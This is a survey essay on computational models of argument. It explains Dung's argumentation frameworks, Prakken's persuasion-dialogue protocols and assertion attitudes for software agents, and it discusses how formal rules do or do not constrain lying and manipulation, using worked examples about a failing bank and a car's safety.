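# Persuasion and deception in computational models of argument

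## Arguments, attacks and the two ways of modelling persuasion

Computational models of argument are formal descriptions of how people build, exchange and judge arguments, precise enough for a computer program to carry out. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want them for two reasons. Programs often have to draw conclusions from incomplete or contradictory information, which people handle by weighing arguments for and against. Programs also have to deal with other parties, human or artificial, who hold different views and may need convincing. *Toward Artificial Argumentation* (Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) describes an early medical example, the Capsule system, which listed the arguments for and against each drug a family doctor might prescribe. In a trial with 42 clinicians and 36 simulated cases, it improved their prescribing.

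Unlike Capsule, which has no stake in the doctor's decision, many arguers have a stake in the outcome. A lawyer, a salesman or a software agent bargaining for its owner chooses arguments to make a particular conclusion prevail. How to model this, and how to tell honest persuasion from dishonest, depends a good deal on what one thinks arguing is for.

### Logic, dialectic and rhetoric

The study of argument has three ancient branches. Walton, in *Media Argumentation*, defines logic as the science of reasoning, dialectic as the study of two parties reasoning together by argument and objection, and rhetoric as the use of argument to persuade. All three can be applied to the same speech, such as a finance minister's promise that the state will rescue a failing bank. A logician asks whether a rescue follows from the promise, a dialectician looks for the objections the promise would have to withstand,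 and a rhetorician asks whether depositors will believe the minister.

Dialectic and rhetoric have been at odds since Plato, who accused the Sophists, paid teachers of argument, of making the worse case look better. Aristotle was milder and called rhetoric the counterpart of dialectic. Van Eemeren and Verheij (2017), in *Argumentation Theory in Formal and Computational Perspective*, describe his dialectic as inquiry through critical dialogue. The partners agree on premises, draw out the consequences, and check whether these fit the claim under discussion. If they find a contradiction, the claim needs revising. His rhetoric deals with matters that cannot be strictly proved, and its typical form is the enthymeme, an incomplete syllogism with premises that the audience will accept. Both arts therefore start from what the other party accepts, which may be one reason nobody has fully separated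 them.

Rhetoric and dialectic each had a modern revival before computer scientists took an interest. In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca regarded an argument as sound if it wins or strengthens the audience's assent. In 1970, the philosopher Charles Hamblin began a "formal dialectic", in which two parties test a thesis under fixed rules of discussion.

Computer science drew on the dialectical side first and more heavily. Several of its fields took up rule-governed dialogues from the early 1990s, according to Prakken's *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006). Researchers in AI and law had realised that legal reasoning has to follow rules of fair procedure as well as logic. Designers of systems of interacting software agents found that a negotiation or a joint plan can turn into a dispute about the facts at any point. *Towards Computational Rhetoric*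 (2002) pointed out that rhetoric had received less attention, and proposed a framework based on Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca. In *Computational Models of Rhetorical Argument*, Crosswhite, Fox and colleagues (2003) adapted theories of rhetoric so that software could implement them.

Surveys divide the field in different ways. Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, report a classification by Bentahar, Moulin and Bélanger (2010) into monological models (which describe the inner structure of an argument), dialogical models (which describe the relations between arguments in an exchange) and rhetorical models (which describe arguments as means of persuasion and consider the audience's perception). Prakken, in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, organises the field's history around inference (what follows from a given body of information)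 and dialogue. For questions about persuasion, it is enough to distinguish dialectical from rhetorical models. Dialectical models evaluate an argument through an exchange of claims and objections under stated rules, whether between two speakers or on paper. Rhetorical models evaluate it by its fit with, and effect on, a particular audience.

### Dung's framework and the failing bank

Most dialectical models rest on a short piece of mathematics from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung set out to give a scientific account of the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the second's government does not recognise his. The second replies that the refusal is mutual, and so far neither has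 won. Then the first calls the second's government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the argument stops there, the first speaker wins.

To capture this, Dung defined an argumentation framework as a pair

AF = (AR, attacks), with attacks ⊆ AR × AR,

where AR is a set of arguments and the second element lists which argument attacks which. On paper this is a directed graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. The definition leaves out everything else, including what the arguments say, how strong they are and who puts them forward.

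A small example comes from Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, and concerns a bank by the name of Hortis:

- A: Hortis will fail, because it has invested massively in securities backed by mortgages.
- B: Hortis will survive, because the finance minister has promised that the state will save it.
- C: The state lacks the means for a rescue, since the bank's debts are too large.

B attacks A and C attacks B, so the graph is a chain, C → B → A. To find out which arguments a reasonable person could accept, Caminada uses a labelling, which marks every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. A labelling is *complete* if it meets three conditions:

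1. If an argument is accepted, all its attackers are rejected.
2. If an argument is rejected, at least one of its attackers is accepted.
3. If an argument is undecided, none of its attackers is accepted, and at least one of them is not rejected.

C has no attackers, so it cannot be rejected, which under condition 2 requires an accepted attacker, or undecided, which under condition 3 requires an attacker of some kind. C is therefore accepted. Since B now has an accepted attacker, conditions 1 and 3 require it to be rejected. A's only attacker, B, is rejected, so A must be accepted by the same reasoning as for C. The chain has exactly one complete labelling, with A and C accepted and B rejected. Logicians say that C *reinstates* A because it removes the objection to A.

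Removing C reverses the result. B no longer has an attacker, so B is accepted and A is rejected. Caminada assigns the three possible states of information to three people.

| Person | Arguments held | A (Hortis will fail) | B (the state will save it) | C (the state lacks the means) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | A | accepted | not known | not known |
| Charles | A, B | rejected | accepted | not known |
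| Bob | A, B, C | accepted | rejected | accepted |

Alex and Bob agree about the bank, but Alex's opinion would change after a conversation with Charles, and Bob's would not. Each new argument reverses the verdict on A. In classical logic, by contrast, a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. Reasoning in which new information can overturn an old conclusion is called *nonmonotonic*. When a listener reasons this way, a speaker who chooses which arguments the listener hears has some power over what the listener concludes.

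"Accepted" means accepted given these three arguments, so the labels do not settle whether Hortis will fail. A fourth argument, such as that a foreign bank has agreed to buy Hortis, could reverse the verdict again. Caminada is content with this because nobody has direct access to the truth about next year's bankruptcies. He suggests that in such cases a person counts as knowing something if they can defend it against criticism. He recognises the awkward consequence that Charles is better informed about A than Alex is, even though Bob would consider Charles's answer wrong.

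### The grounded labelling

Some graphs have more than one complete labelling. In the standard example, the "Nixon diamond", two arguments attack each other. One is that Nixon was a Quaker and therefore a pacifist, and the other is that he was a Republican and therefore not a pacifist. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, lists the three complete labellings: accept the first and reject the second, accept the second and reject the first, or leave both undecided. He reads each as a position someone could reasonably hold.

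The *grounded labelling* is the most cautious of the complete labellings. It accepts and rejects as little as possible and leaves as much as possible undecided, and every framework has exactly one. Dung obtained it from a function F. For any set of arguments S, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, meaning that some member of S attacks each of their attackers. Begin with the empty set ∅ and apply F repeatedly:

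F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C}, F({A, C}) = {A, C}.

The first step collects the arguments with no attackers, and the second adds A, because C attacks A's only attacker. The third step changes nothing, so the procedure stops. The collected arguments are accepted, those they attack are rejected, and any others are undecided. In the Nixon diamond, both arguments have an attacker and the empty set attacks nothing, so the procedure collects nothing and both arguments stay undecided. A bolder reasoner can instead use the *preferred* labellings, which accept as much as possible, but the Nixon diamond has two of these, each accepting one argument and rejecting the other, and the reasoner still has to choose between them.

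An argument cannot always be left undecided. In the bank example, Bob must accept or reject each of the three arguments. In other cases, undecided is the only possible label. Caminada imagines Bert saying that Ernie is unreliable, Ernie saying the same of Elmo, and Elmo saying it of Bert. If we accept Bert's statement, we must reject Ernie's, which leaves Elmo's without an effective attacker. We must then accept Elmo's statement and reject Bert's, which contradicts the starting assumption. Assuming that Bert's statement is rejected leads to a similar contradiction, so the only complete labelling leaves all three statements undecided.

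The labelling depends on which attacks the modeller includes. In the quarrel between the two countries, the complaints about recognition attack each other, so without the charge of terrorism the grounded labelling leaves both undecided. In the bank example, B attacks A but A does not attack B, so without C the labelling rejects A. If A also attacked B, Charles would be undecided, while Bob's verdicts would stay the same. The framework does not determine which attacks to include, because its definition takes them as given. Other formalisms specify when one argument attacks another. In one that Atkinson and colleagues describe, an argument is a pair (Φ, α), where Φ is a set of statements that logically entails the claim α, and one argument can attack another by contradicting its claim or one of its premises.

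### Belief and commitment

Alex, Charles and Bob have so far said exactly what they think. Real arguers may not, so models of dialogue separate belief from commitment. A belief is what someone privately takes to be true, while a commitment is a statement they have publicly taken on in a dialogue, whether or not they believe it. Prakken assumes no connection between the two and gives the example of an accused person who defends their innocence in court while knowing they are guilty.

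The idea goes back to Hamblin, who gave each speaker a "commitment store", a running record of what that speaker has publicly accepted. He avoided the word "believed" because he thought it too psychological for a theory of argument. *A dialogue model of belief* adds a practical reason that mattered to AI researchers. Suppose a rule allows one software agent to tell another something only if the first believes it and can establish that the second does not. A programmer may be unable to find out what either agent believes, especially if other people built them, but anyone with the transcript can check the agents' commitments.

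The drawback of this convenience is that a formal dialogue counts persuasion as successful once a respondent becomes committed to a statement they were not committed to before. Charles could grant that Hortis will fail just to end the conversation, while still expecting a rescue, and the model would record a success. *A dialogue model of belief* acknowledges that in real life one might not call him persuaded until his belief had changed. Lying raises a similar difficulty. A speaker who contradicts an earlier commitment may have forgotten it or changed their mind, whereas a liar has to believe that the statement is false, and a list of commitments doesn't show what a speaker believes. The paper's remedy is to infer beliefs as the best explanation of what speakers say and do, and to revise them if further evidence requires it. That seems reasonable for ordinary speakers, but careful liars try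 to leave misleading evidence.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Broadly, persuasion is getting someone to accept, believe or do something by communicating with them. Prakken uses a narrower notion from the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, the *persuasion dialogue*, which starts from a conflict of opinion and aims to resolve it by argument. Each participant tries to persuade the others, and the conflict ends when they all share one point of view.

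Deception is intentionally causing a false belief. The obvious way to do this is to lie, which means saying something one believes to be false, but true statements can also deceive. For example, someone selling a car tells a half-truth if they praise its new tyres, don't mention its faulty brakes and let the buyer conclude that the car is safe. Caminada uses the word "deception" more narrowly than most people do, for roughly this second kind of case.

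Manipulation is harder to define. A working definition is influence that bypasses or misuses the listener's reasoning. It need not involve a false belief. Telling someone a true but frightening story to stop them from weighing the odds would be manipulation. Theorists disagree about where fair persuasion ends and manipulation begins, partly because fair persuasion also relies on mental shortcuts. Walton observes that logicians used to class many of the arguments in advertisements and political speeches as fallacies. Logicians increasingly treat these arguments as fallible rules of thumb that are useful for deciding under uncertainty, though a speaker can also use them to take unfair advantage of an opponent or deceive a mass audience. On that view, one has to look at how a speaker used an argument, not at its form, to tell whether it is manipulative.

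The dialectical and rhetorical models differ most plainly over what counts as success for an argument. In a dialectical model, an argument succeeds if it withstands the objections that the rules allow, so that it is accepted in the labelling or its proponent wins the dialogue. This does not depend on anyone's psychology. In a rhetorical model, an argument succeeds if it suits the audience and leads them to accept its conclusion or act on it. It can therefore succeed despite a fatal objection, as long as the audience never thinks of that objection. It can also fail when there is no such objection, because the audience distrusts the speaker or cares about something else.

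Van Eemeren and Verheij note that rhetorical theorists usually use "effectiveness" to mean a right to acceptance, which speakers earn through the quality of their arguments, and that a separate field, persuasion research, measures actual changes of attitude. A model of rhetorical effectiveness might therefore describe well what ought to appeal to an audience but still be poor at predicting what will persuade it.

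Many systems mix the two approaches. Atkinson and colleagues distinguish five layers in computational models: the structure of arguments, the relations between them, dialogue, assessment and rhetoric. They add that the layers overlap, since a speaker's goals can influence which arguments a system builds, when it uses them and how sceptically it assesses them. Value-based frameworks, for instance, keep Dung's graph but use the audience's ranking of values to determine which attacks succeed. Walton thinks that rhetoric and dialectic depend on each other, because speakers use rhetoric to find arguments and dialectic to evaluate them. A politician on television cannot question the viewers, and so has to imagine a dialogue with them, working out what they would accept and where they would object. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues,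 2026) describes a debating system built on Prakken's rules. In some versions, one component works out the permitted replies and another picks the most persuasive. The study found that the debaters whom a crowd judged most persuasive were often not those who won under the rules.

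## Persuasion as a contest under rules: the dialectical view

In the dialectical view, the rules of a debate state how people ought to settle a disagreement. If a crowd prefers the debater who lost under the rules, a supporter of this view need not conclude that the rules are wrong, because many things irrelevant to the disagreement can sway a crowd. The modern case for the view began in 1970 with Hamblin's complaint about logic textbooks.

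### Why judge persuasion by rules

The textbooks defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not. Hamblin showed how badly this definition works, as Visser, Budzynska and Reed recount in *A Critical Discussion Game for Prohibiting Fallacies* (2017). It doesn't specify to whom the argument must seem valid. Some recognised fallacies are not arguments, and others are valid. Suppose Alice proposes a holiday in Poznań, Bob asks why, and Alice answers that their holiday destination should be Poznań. Any statement follows from itself, so most systems of logic count her argument as valid, but Bob asked for a reason and Alice only repeated her claim. In a second example, Bob calls Dundee a very interesting city. When Alice asks why, he defends the weaker claim that it has some interest, because it is close to the Highlands. That may be a decent reason for the weaker claim, but Bob was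 supposed to defend his original one.

Both faults are easy to see in a transcript of the conversation, given some rules about how to answer a request for reasons, but they do not show up in the argument alone. Hamblin's formal dialectic therefore treats a fallacy as a breach of the rules of dialogue.

The sensible rules for a dialogue depend on its purpose. Prakken adopts a principle from Lauri Carlson's work on dialogue games, that an utterance is appropriate if it furthers the goal of the dialogue. Walton and Krabbe sorted dialogues into six main types by their goals and by what the participants know and want at the start. In a persuasion dialogue, the participants try to resolve a conflict of opinion, while in a negotiation they try to settle a conflict of interest by making a deal. In information seeking, one party asks for something it believes the other knows, while in an inquiry both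 work on a question that neither can answer alone. Participants in a deliberation try to decide what to do, and those in a quarrel use words as a substitute for fighting.

Walton and Krabbe did not claim that the list was complete, and a conversation can move from one type to another. Two people haggling over a used car enter a persuasion dialogue as soon as they disagree about whether it is safe. The change matters for the rules because a threat to walk away is an ordinary move in a negotiation but gives the other person no reason to believe that the car is safe or unsafe.

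Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst worked out the most detailed rules for persuasion in their theory of pragma-dialectics. The theory centres on the *critical discussion*, an ideal procedure with four stages for resolving a difference of opinion reasonably. In the confrontation stage, the parties bring their disagreement into the open. In the opening stage, they agree on some shared premises and on who will defend the claim (the protagonist) and who will question it (the antagonist). In the argumentation stage, the protagonist gives arguments and the antagonist tests them. In the concluding stage, they settle what the testing has shown. Fifteen rules set out the rights and duties of both parties.

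The critical discussion is a model of how people should argue, and few real arguments look like it. Visser and colleagues defend the choice of an ideal model by arguing that a model of how people actually argue would include their bad habits, and so could not be used to identify them. They add that the rules are more than a philosopher's preference, since a series of empirical studies by van Eemeren and two colleagues supports the claim that people generally accept them.

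The dialectical view is well suited to the many disputes in which nobody can look up the answer, so a judge cannot simply score the parties by the truth of what they say. The judge can still check whether each party had the chance to ask for reasons, whether the other party answered, and whether anyone changed the claim halfway through. Courts place great weight on such checks. Prakken, following Ronald Loui, asks that the rules be fair and effective. Persuading someone under fair rules means giving reasons that the listener is free to attack, which is a stricter standard than most advertisers would want to meet.

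### The parts of a dialogue system

Prakken's account of such rules covers most of the systems that others have proposed. According to Prakken, in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, a dialogue system has the following parts:

- a *topic language*, Lt, for the subject under discussion, which contains the negation of every sentence in it;
- a *communication language*, Lc, of speech acts such as claiming or conceding, each with a sentence of the topic language as its content;
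- a purpose, and participants with roles, where a *proponent* of a topic holds a positive view of it, an *opponent* doubts it, and any third parties are neutral;
- a *context*, K, of fixed knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant laws in a lawsuit;
- a logic, which determines what follows from what;
- *effect rules*, which state how each move changes the participants' commitments;
- a *protocol*, which states the moves allowed at each point; and
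- *outcome rules*, which in a persuasion dialogue determine who wins and who loses.

Two of these parts do most of the work. For each participant a, the effect rules are a function

C_a : M^(<∞) → Pow(Lt),

where M^(<∞) is the set of all finite sequences of moves and Pow(Lt) is the set of all subsets of the topic language. Given the moves so far, the function returns the set of sentences to which a is committed. Only the latest move and the commitments just before it make a difference. The protocol is a function

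Pr : Pow(Lt) × D → Pow(Lc),

where D is the set of legal finite dialogues. Given the context and a legal dialogue d, it returns the moves allowed next, and d followed by a move m is legal exactly when m is among them. A dialogue has ended when Pr returns the empty set.

Systems differ in the moves they offer, but six are common.

| Move | What the speaker does | Usual replies | Change in the speaker's commitments |
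|---|---|---|---|
| claim φ | asserts φ | why φ; claim not-φ; concede φ | adds φ |
| why φ | asks for reasons for φ | φ since S; retract φ | none |
| φ since S | gives the premises S as reasons for φ | ask why, or concede, any premise; a counterargument | adds the premises S |
| concede φ | admits φ | none | adds φ |
| retract φ | gives up φ | none | removes φ |
| question φ | asks whether the other party thinks φ | claim φ; claim not-φ; retract φ | none |

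Some systems add more to the speaker's commitments after a "since" move. In Walton and Krabbe's system, for instance, a speaker who gives an incomplete argument also becomes committed to the unstated premise "if S, then φ", which the other party can also challenge.

A dialogue system does not specify how to play well, just as the rules of chess leave the choice of opening to the players. Prakken defines a strategy as a function that picks a participant's move whenever it is their turn, and he treats it as part of the participant's design. On this view, deciding to say something false is also a matter of strategy.

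### Paul and Olga

In Prakken's running example, Paul claims that a car is safe and Olga doubts this. The table lists what each of them is committed to after every move, with P for Paul's moves and O for Olga's. "Reports" stands for the statement that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause, and "unreliable" for the statement that newspapers are unreliable sources on technology.

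| Move | Paul's commitments | Olga's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| P1: claim safe | safe | none |
| O2: why safe? | safe | none |
| P3: safe, since it has an airbag | safe, airbag | none |
| O4: concede airbag | safe, airbag | airbag |
| O5: claim not safe | safe, airbag | airbag, not safe |
| P6: why not safe? | safe, airbag | airbag, not safe |
| O7: not safe, since reports | safe, airbag | airbag, not safe, reports |
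| P8: concede reports | safe, airbag, reports | airbag, not safe, reports |
| P9: that proves nothing, since unreliable | safe, airbag, reports, unreliable | airbag, not safe, reports |
| O10: not safe, since its top speed is very high | safe, airbag, reports, unreliable | airbag, not safe, reports, high speed |
| P11: retract safe | airbag, reports, unreliable | airbag, not safe, reports, high speed |

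Olga and Paul attack each other's arguments in different ways. At O7 Olga argues for the opposite of Paul's conclusion, which logicians call a *rebutting* counterargument. Paul replies at P9 with an *undercutting* counterargument, granting that the newspapers printed the reports but denying that this is strong evidence about airbags. Olga never replies to P9. She turns to the top speed instead, and once Paul gives in she no longer needs an answer about newspapers.

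At the end, Paul is no longer committed to his claim that the car is safe, but he has not committed himself to Olga's claim that it is unsafe.

### Winning and losing

The outcome rules make this a win for Olga. For any dialogue and topic t, Prakken defines a set w of winners and a set l of losers, and requires that

w ∩ l = ∅, and w = ∅ if and only if l = ∅.

A two-party dialogue has either no winner and no loser or exactly one of each. The proponent can win only while still committed to t, and the opponent only while not committed to it, so neither can win by changing sides. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the scores always add up to zero, making the dialogue a *zero-sum* game. Prakken suggests that this zero-sum property may be the main difference between persuasion and information seeking, deliberation or inquiry.

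The scoring does not count everything a participant might value. Under the outcome rules Paul has lost, even though he might be glad to learn that his car is dangerous before he takes it on a motorway. A participant who cares only about the score has a reason to hide every weak point. Whether better rules could remove that reason is a question for game theory.

The rule for winning a dialogue depends on whether its purpose is *pure persuasion* or *conflict resolution*. In pure persuasion, the proponent wins if both sides end up committed to t, and the opponent wins if neither side does. The dialogue stops as soon as one of these happens, as it does when Paul retracts at P11. In conflict resolution, the outcome can depend on more than the parties' commitments. Prakken's example is a criminal trial, in which the court can convict a suspect who maintains their innocence to the end. A party can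 hold out indefinitely in pure persuasion, but a judge can rule against a party that holds out, which gives the parties a reason to deceive the judge rather than each other.

Prakken's own 2005 protocol also has a rule for who is ahead at any point. Every reply either attacks an earlier move, for example by asking "why?" about a claim, or surrenders to it, for example by conceding the claim. A move is *in* if the other party has surrendered to it or if all the attacks on it are *out*. Otherwise it is out. The proponent is ahead while the opening claim is in.

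The example needs a small change to fit, because this protocol has no counterclaims and Olga must attack Paul's airbag argument directly. When she cites the newspaper reports, her argument is unanswered and therefore in. Paul's airbag argument is then out, which leaves her original "why?" in and his claim out, so Olga is ahead. Paul's remark about unreliable newspapers makes her argument out and his airbag argument in again, so he takes the lead. Olga's point about the top speed puts her ahead again, and Paul has no answer. Each of these arguments changes who is ahead, just as each new argument reversed the verdict on the bank in the case of Hortis. Prakken has proved several results that link being ahead in the dialogue with what the arguments exchanged so far support.

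The protocol also requires each move to be *relevant*, meaning that defeating its target would put the speaker ahead. Olga could not have used her turn to attack a remark of Paul's that made no difference to the claim about safety. She could still choose which of his relevant moves to attack, and she could return later to one she had skipped.

### Fallacies as breaches of the rules

On the dialectical view, much of what people call manipulative argument breaks this sort of rule. Visser and colleagues tested the limits of this idea by turning part of the critical discussion into a game that a computer can run. Their heavily simplified version has one claim, one party who defends it, and one who doubts it without asserting the opposite. People can play the game online against each other or against artificial players.

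In their example, the claim is that Britain should disarm, and the players share three starting points: using nuclear weapons can never be morally justified, Britain is a leading power in world affairs, and non-proliferation (stopping the spread of such weapons) deserves support. The protagonist has to open with an argument, for instance that Britain should disarm because promoting non-proliferation is good. The antagonist can accept the argument, doubt the reason, or doubt that the reason supports the claim. If she doubts the reason, the protagonist can check it against the shared starting points, which in this case include it. If she doubts the link, he can call on an outside procedure to test the inference. The game ends when she accepts the claim or he retracts it.

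Several traditional fallacies are impossible under these rules. The opening argument must be for the exact claim at issue, so the protagonist cannot retreat to saying that Britain *could* disarm, as Bob did over Dundee. The reason must differ from the claim, which rules out begging the question. The antagonist can always express doubt, so the protagonist cannot use a threat to prevent it. The link between reason and claim is recorded as a commitment, so a player who has accepted it cannot later deny that it was part of the argument. If the protagonist has to retract, the game ends, and the antagonist cannot treat the retraction as proof that Britain should *not* disarm. That would be an *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, the fallacy Olga would have committed if she had taken Paul's retraction as proof that the car was unsafe.

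These rules offer real protection, though some are weaker than they appear. The rule against begging the question checks whether the reason and the claim are the same proposition. Alice's answer about Poznań reworded her proposal, but it would pass unless someone had told the program that the two sentences mean the same thing. The rule about doubt preserves the antagonist's option to doubt, but it cannot help an antagonist who is too frightened to use it.

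Visser and colleagues list other fallacies that the game does not capture at all. It does not distinguish between kinds of argument, such as arguments from analogy or from popular opinion, so its rules cannot separate a false analogy from a fair one or detect a hasty generalisation. Because only one party has a claim to defend, the game also has no rule against misrepresenting the other party's position (the straw man) or evading the burden of proof. Extending the game may fix these omissions.

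A harder problem is that many moves are fallacious only to a degree. A personal attack can be a reasonable reply to an argument that rests on someone's expertise, but it is unreasonable when the person's character is irrelevant to the issue. Visser and colleagues leave open how to represent these degrees in a program that can only allow or forbid a move.

### A liar who follows the rules

Because Prakken's definitions don't connect commitments to beliefs, nothing so far requires the participants to believe what they say. Suppose Paul believes that newspapers are reliable about technology. His remark at P9 is then a lie, but it is still legal, and it puts him ahead until Olga thinks of the top speed.

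Prakken gives a formal example of the same thing. The proponent wins back the lead with an argument that rests on a statement s, which is not among its beliefs, and Prakken notes that the move is still legal. He lists "the participants can lie" among the drawbacks of his protocol. The opponent can ask why s is true, and the proponent must then give a reason, but it can invent that too.

Dialogue rules offer some defence because they can hold speakers to what they have already said. In Walton and Krabbe's system, a participant whose commitments contradict each other must resolve the contradiction if the other party demands it. A participant whose commitments imply the other party's claim must either concede the claim or retract one of those commitments. Lawyers use the same method in cross-examination. In an example of Prakken's, a witness says that the suspect was at home with her on the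 day in question. When the prosecutor questions her, she agrees that she is a student and that the day fell in the summer holiday. He then asks whether all students are away during the summer holiday, which would contradict her testimony.

Walton and Krabbe's system can represent this exchange because it lets participants ask about almost anything at any time, though this also lets them wander off the subject. Prakken's protocol cannot represent it, because the prosecutor's first two questions neither attack nor surrender to anything the witness has said. The rules that keep a discussion on topic therefore exclude one of the better ways to expose a liar. Even when allowed, this kind of questioning detects inconsistency rather than lying, so a liar who has prepared a coherent story passes, and a truthful witness with a poor memory for dates may fail.

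Most protocols also let a dishonest participant avoid losing by asking "why?" of each new premise forever. Prakken calls this filibustering and describes two remedies. One is a context of agreed facts that nobody may challenge. The other is a referee who can reverse the burden of proof, so that the person who challenged a premise has to argue against it. Both remedies are familiar from the courts. The first also limits lying, but only about the agreed facts.

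A defender of the dialectical view might say that all of this is outside the protocol's scope. Prakken reports a disagreement on this point. One school, which includes him, Walton and Krabbe, holds that a protocol should enforce only coherent discussion, and that whether the participants are rational or honest depends on their design. The other holds that the protocol should also enforce rationality and trustworthiness.

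### Asserting only what one's beliefs support

Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud belong to the second school. In their systems, each software agent has a store of beliefs, ranked by how firmly it holds them, and an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. The rules refer directly to this store. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002), in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, defined two *assertion attitudes*, and Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, added a third:

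- A *confident* agent can assert anything for which it has an argument.
- A *careful* agent can do so only if it has no stronger argument for the opposite.
- A *thoughtful* agent can assert only what it has an acceptable argument for, meaning one that survives all the objections the agent can construct, as in the grounded labelling.

Three *acceptance attitudes* set matching standards for believing others. A *credulous* agent accepts any claim backed by an argument, a *cautious* agent does so only if it has no stronger argument for the opposite claim, and a *skeptical* agent accepts a claim only if the argument for it is acceptable.

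In the persuasion protocol, one agent asserts a claim. The other accepts the claim if its attitude allows, asserts the opposite if it can, and otherwise challenges the claim. The first agent must answer a challenge with the premises that support the claim, and the second then responds to each premise in the same way. The persuader has the burden of proof, so it fails if one agent has an argument for the claim, the other has one against it, and neither argument is stronger.

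Paul's lie about newspapers is illegal under this protocol. If he believes that newspapers are reliable and has no argument to the contrary, none of the three attitudes allows him to assert that they are not.

An agent's attitudes to assertion and acceptance need not match. A confident but skeptical agent can assert things that it would not accept from someone else. Parsons and colleagues say that one agent *misleads* another if it convinces the other of something that it would not accept itself, and they call an agent *reliable* if it can assert only what it would accept. Of the nine combinations of attitudes, five are reliable: careful with cautious, thoughtful with skeptical, and all three that involve a credulous agent. Credulous agents are reliable only because their standard for acceptance is so low. They accept anything that has an argument behind it, which includes everything they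 can assert.

The two better combinations guarantee limits on what one agent can convince the other of. If both agents are careful and cautious, one can convince the other of a claim only if the persuader believes it more strongly than either agent believes the opposite. If both are thoughtful and skeptical, one can convince the other only of claims that are acceptable to both when the dialogue ends.

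These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because "acceptable to both" means acceptable given what each agent believes and has heard. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, prove that two thoughtful and skeptical agents can agree on something that their combined knowledge would defeat. Their proof uses letters, but an example about a car shows the same problem. Suppose Paul knows that his car has an airbag, that cars with airbags are safe, and that his car has missed a recall repair. Olga knows that a car without the repair is not safe. Paul says the car is safe and Olga accepts it. Paul does not mention the repair because he does not know that it matters, and Olga has no reason to ask. They reach the wrong conclusion even though neither has lied to or misled the other.

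The same paper shows that the order of arguments can change the result. A speaker with two lines of argument for a conclusion may succeed by opening with one and fail by opening with the other, because the latter gives the listener material for attacking both. Parsons and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants agents with some rhetorical skill will welcome this effect. Another designer may see a dialogue as something like an auction, in which the result should depend on what the participants know and not on how cleverly they play, and will want to remove the effect. To remove it, the agents would have to present everything that bears on the question, and the paper gives no efficient way to work out in advance what that is.

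Prakken found a stranger problem, which arises because each agent in these systems reasons from its own beliefs together with the other's public commitments. Suppose Paul believes that his car is safe because it has an airbag, while Olga believes just as firmly that it has no airbag. When Paul claims that the car is safe, his claim becomes a public commitment that Olga can use as a premise, so "the car is safe" trivially supports itself. She has no argument that the car is unsafe, and although her belief about the airbag would undermine Paul's reasons, he hasn't given any yet. The rules therefore oblige her to concede, whatever her acceptance attitude.

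In this case, a rule meant to keep persuasion honest allowed Paul to persuade Olga by assertion alone. Prakken suggests that agents should either reason only from their own beliefs and commitments or take into account how reliable each source is. Under the first option, agents ignore what others say and so cannot learn from them.

More basically, nobody outside an agent can tell whether it is keeping to its attitude. Prakken calls a protocol's semantics *public* if the set of legal moves never depends on what the participants privately believe. His own protocol has a public semantics, so anyone with a transcript can check whether a move was legal. The protocols of Parsons and colleagues do not have one. If Paul says that newspapers are unreliable, the legality of the move depends on whether he has a suitable argument among his beliefs, which the transcript does not show. Parsons and colleagues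 acknowledge that their results do not prevent an agent from lying if it has a strong enough reason to.

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh had raised a similar objection to languages for software agents that define a message's meaning by the sender's beliefs and intentions. He argues that such definitions do not suit most applications, because the agents are independent, differently built, and have beliefs that nobody can determine in a uniform way. The systems of Parsons and colleagues partly address this objection. In them, an agent that asserts something also takes on a public duty to produce its argument when challenged, and anyone can see whether it does. This duty gives some protection against careless assertions but less against a liar, who can make up the premises along with the conclusion.

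Inspecting the agent's beliefs would not fully solve the problem either. In ordinary propositional logic, deciding whether a set of beliefs contains an argument for a given conclusion is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Computer scientists think such problems are even harder than NP-complete ones, which are already slow to solve. An inspector with complete access to Paul's beliefs might therefore still be unable to tell whether he was entitled to his claim, and Paul himself might not work it out in time to speak. Simpler logical languages make the proofs faster but can express less.

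Assertion attitudes are therefore most useful when one team designs all the agents and can build in the attitudes. If the agents belong to rival owners, each owner has to trust that the others have built the attitudes into their agents too.

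## Persuasion as fitting arguments to an audience's values: the rhetorical view

Two people can follow every rule of a fair discussion, agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon gives the example of a tax debate in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*. One side wants to raise taxes to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would work and that equality and enterprise are both good. They disagree only about which matters more, and neither has made a mistake that the other could point out.

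Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca wrote *The New Rhetoric* with such disagreements in mind. People who argue are always addressing someone, and in their view an argument's force depends on that audience as well as on its content and the objections to it. Perelman had a background in law, where such disagreements come up daily. Both parties to a lawsuit may have sound arguments, but the judge has to choose between them and justify the choice to the losing side, other judges and the public. Perelman expected judges to do this by considering which values the legislature meant to protect.

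### Questions of fact and questions of action

Philosophers have often regarded rhetoric as cheating. Kock (2023), in *The Difference between the Rhetorical and the Philosophical Concepts of Argumentation*, traces the charge to Plato, who defined rhetoric by its aim of persuading. Locke called rhetoric's devices "perfect cheats", and Kant thought that an art of using people's weaknesses for one's own purposes deserved no respect.

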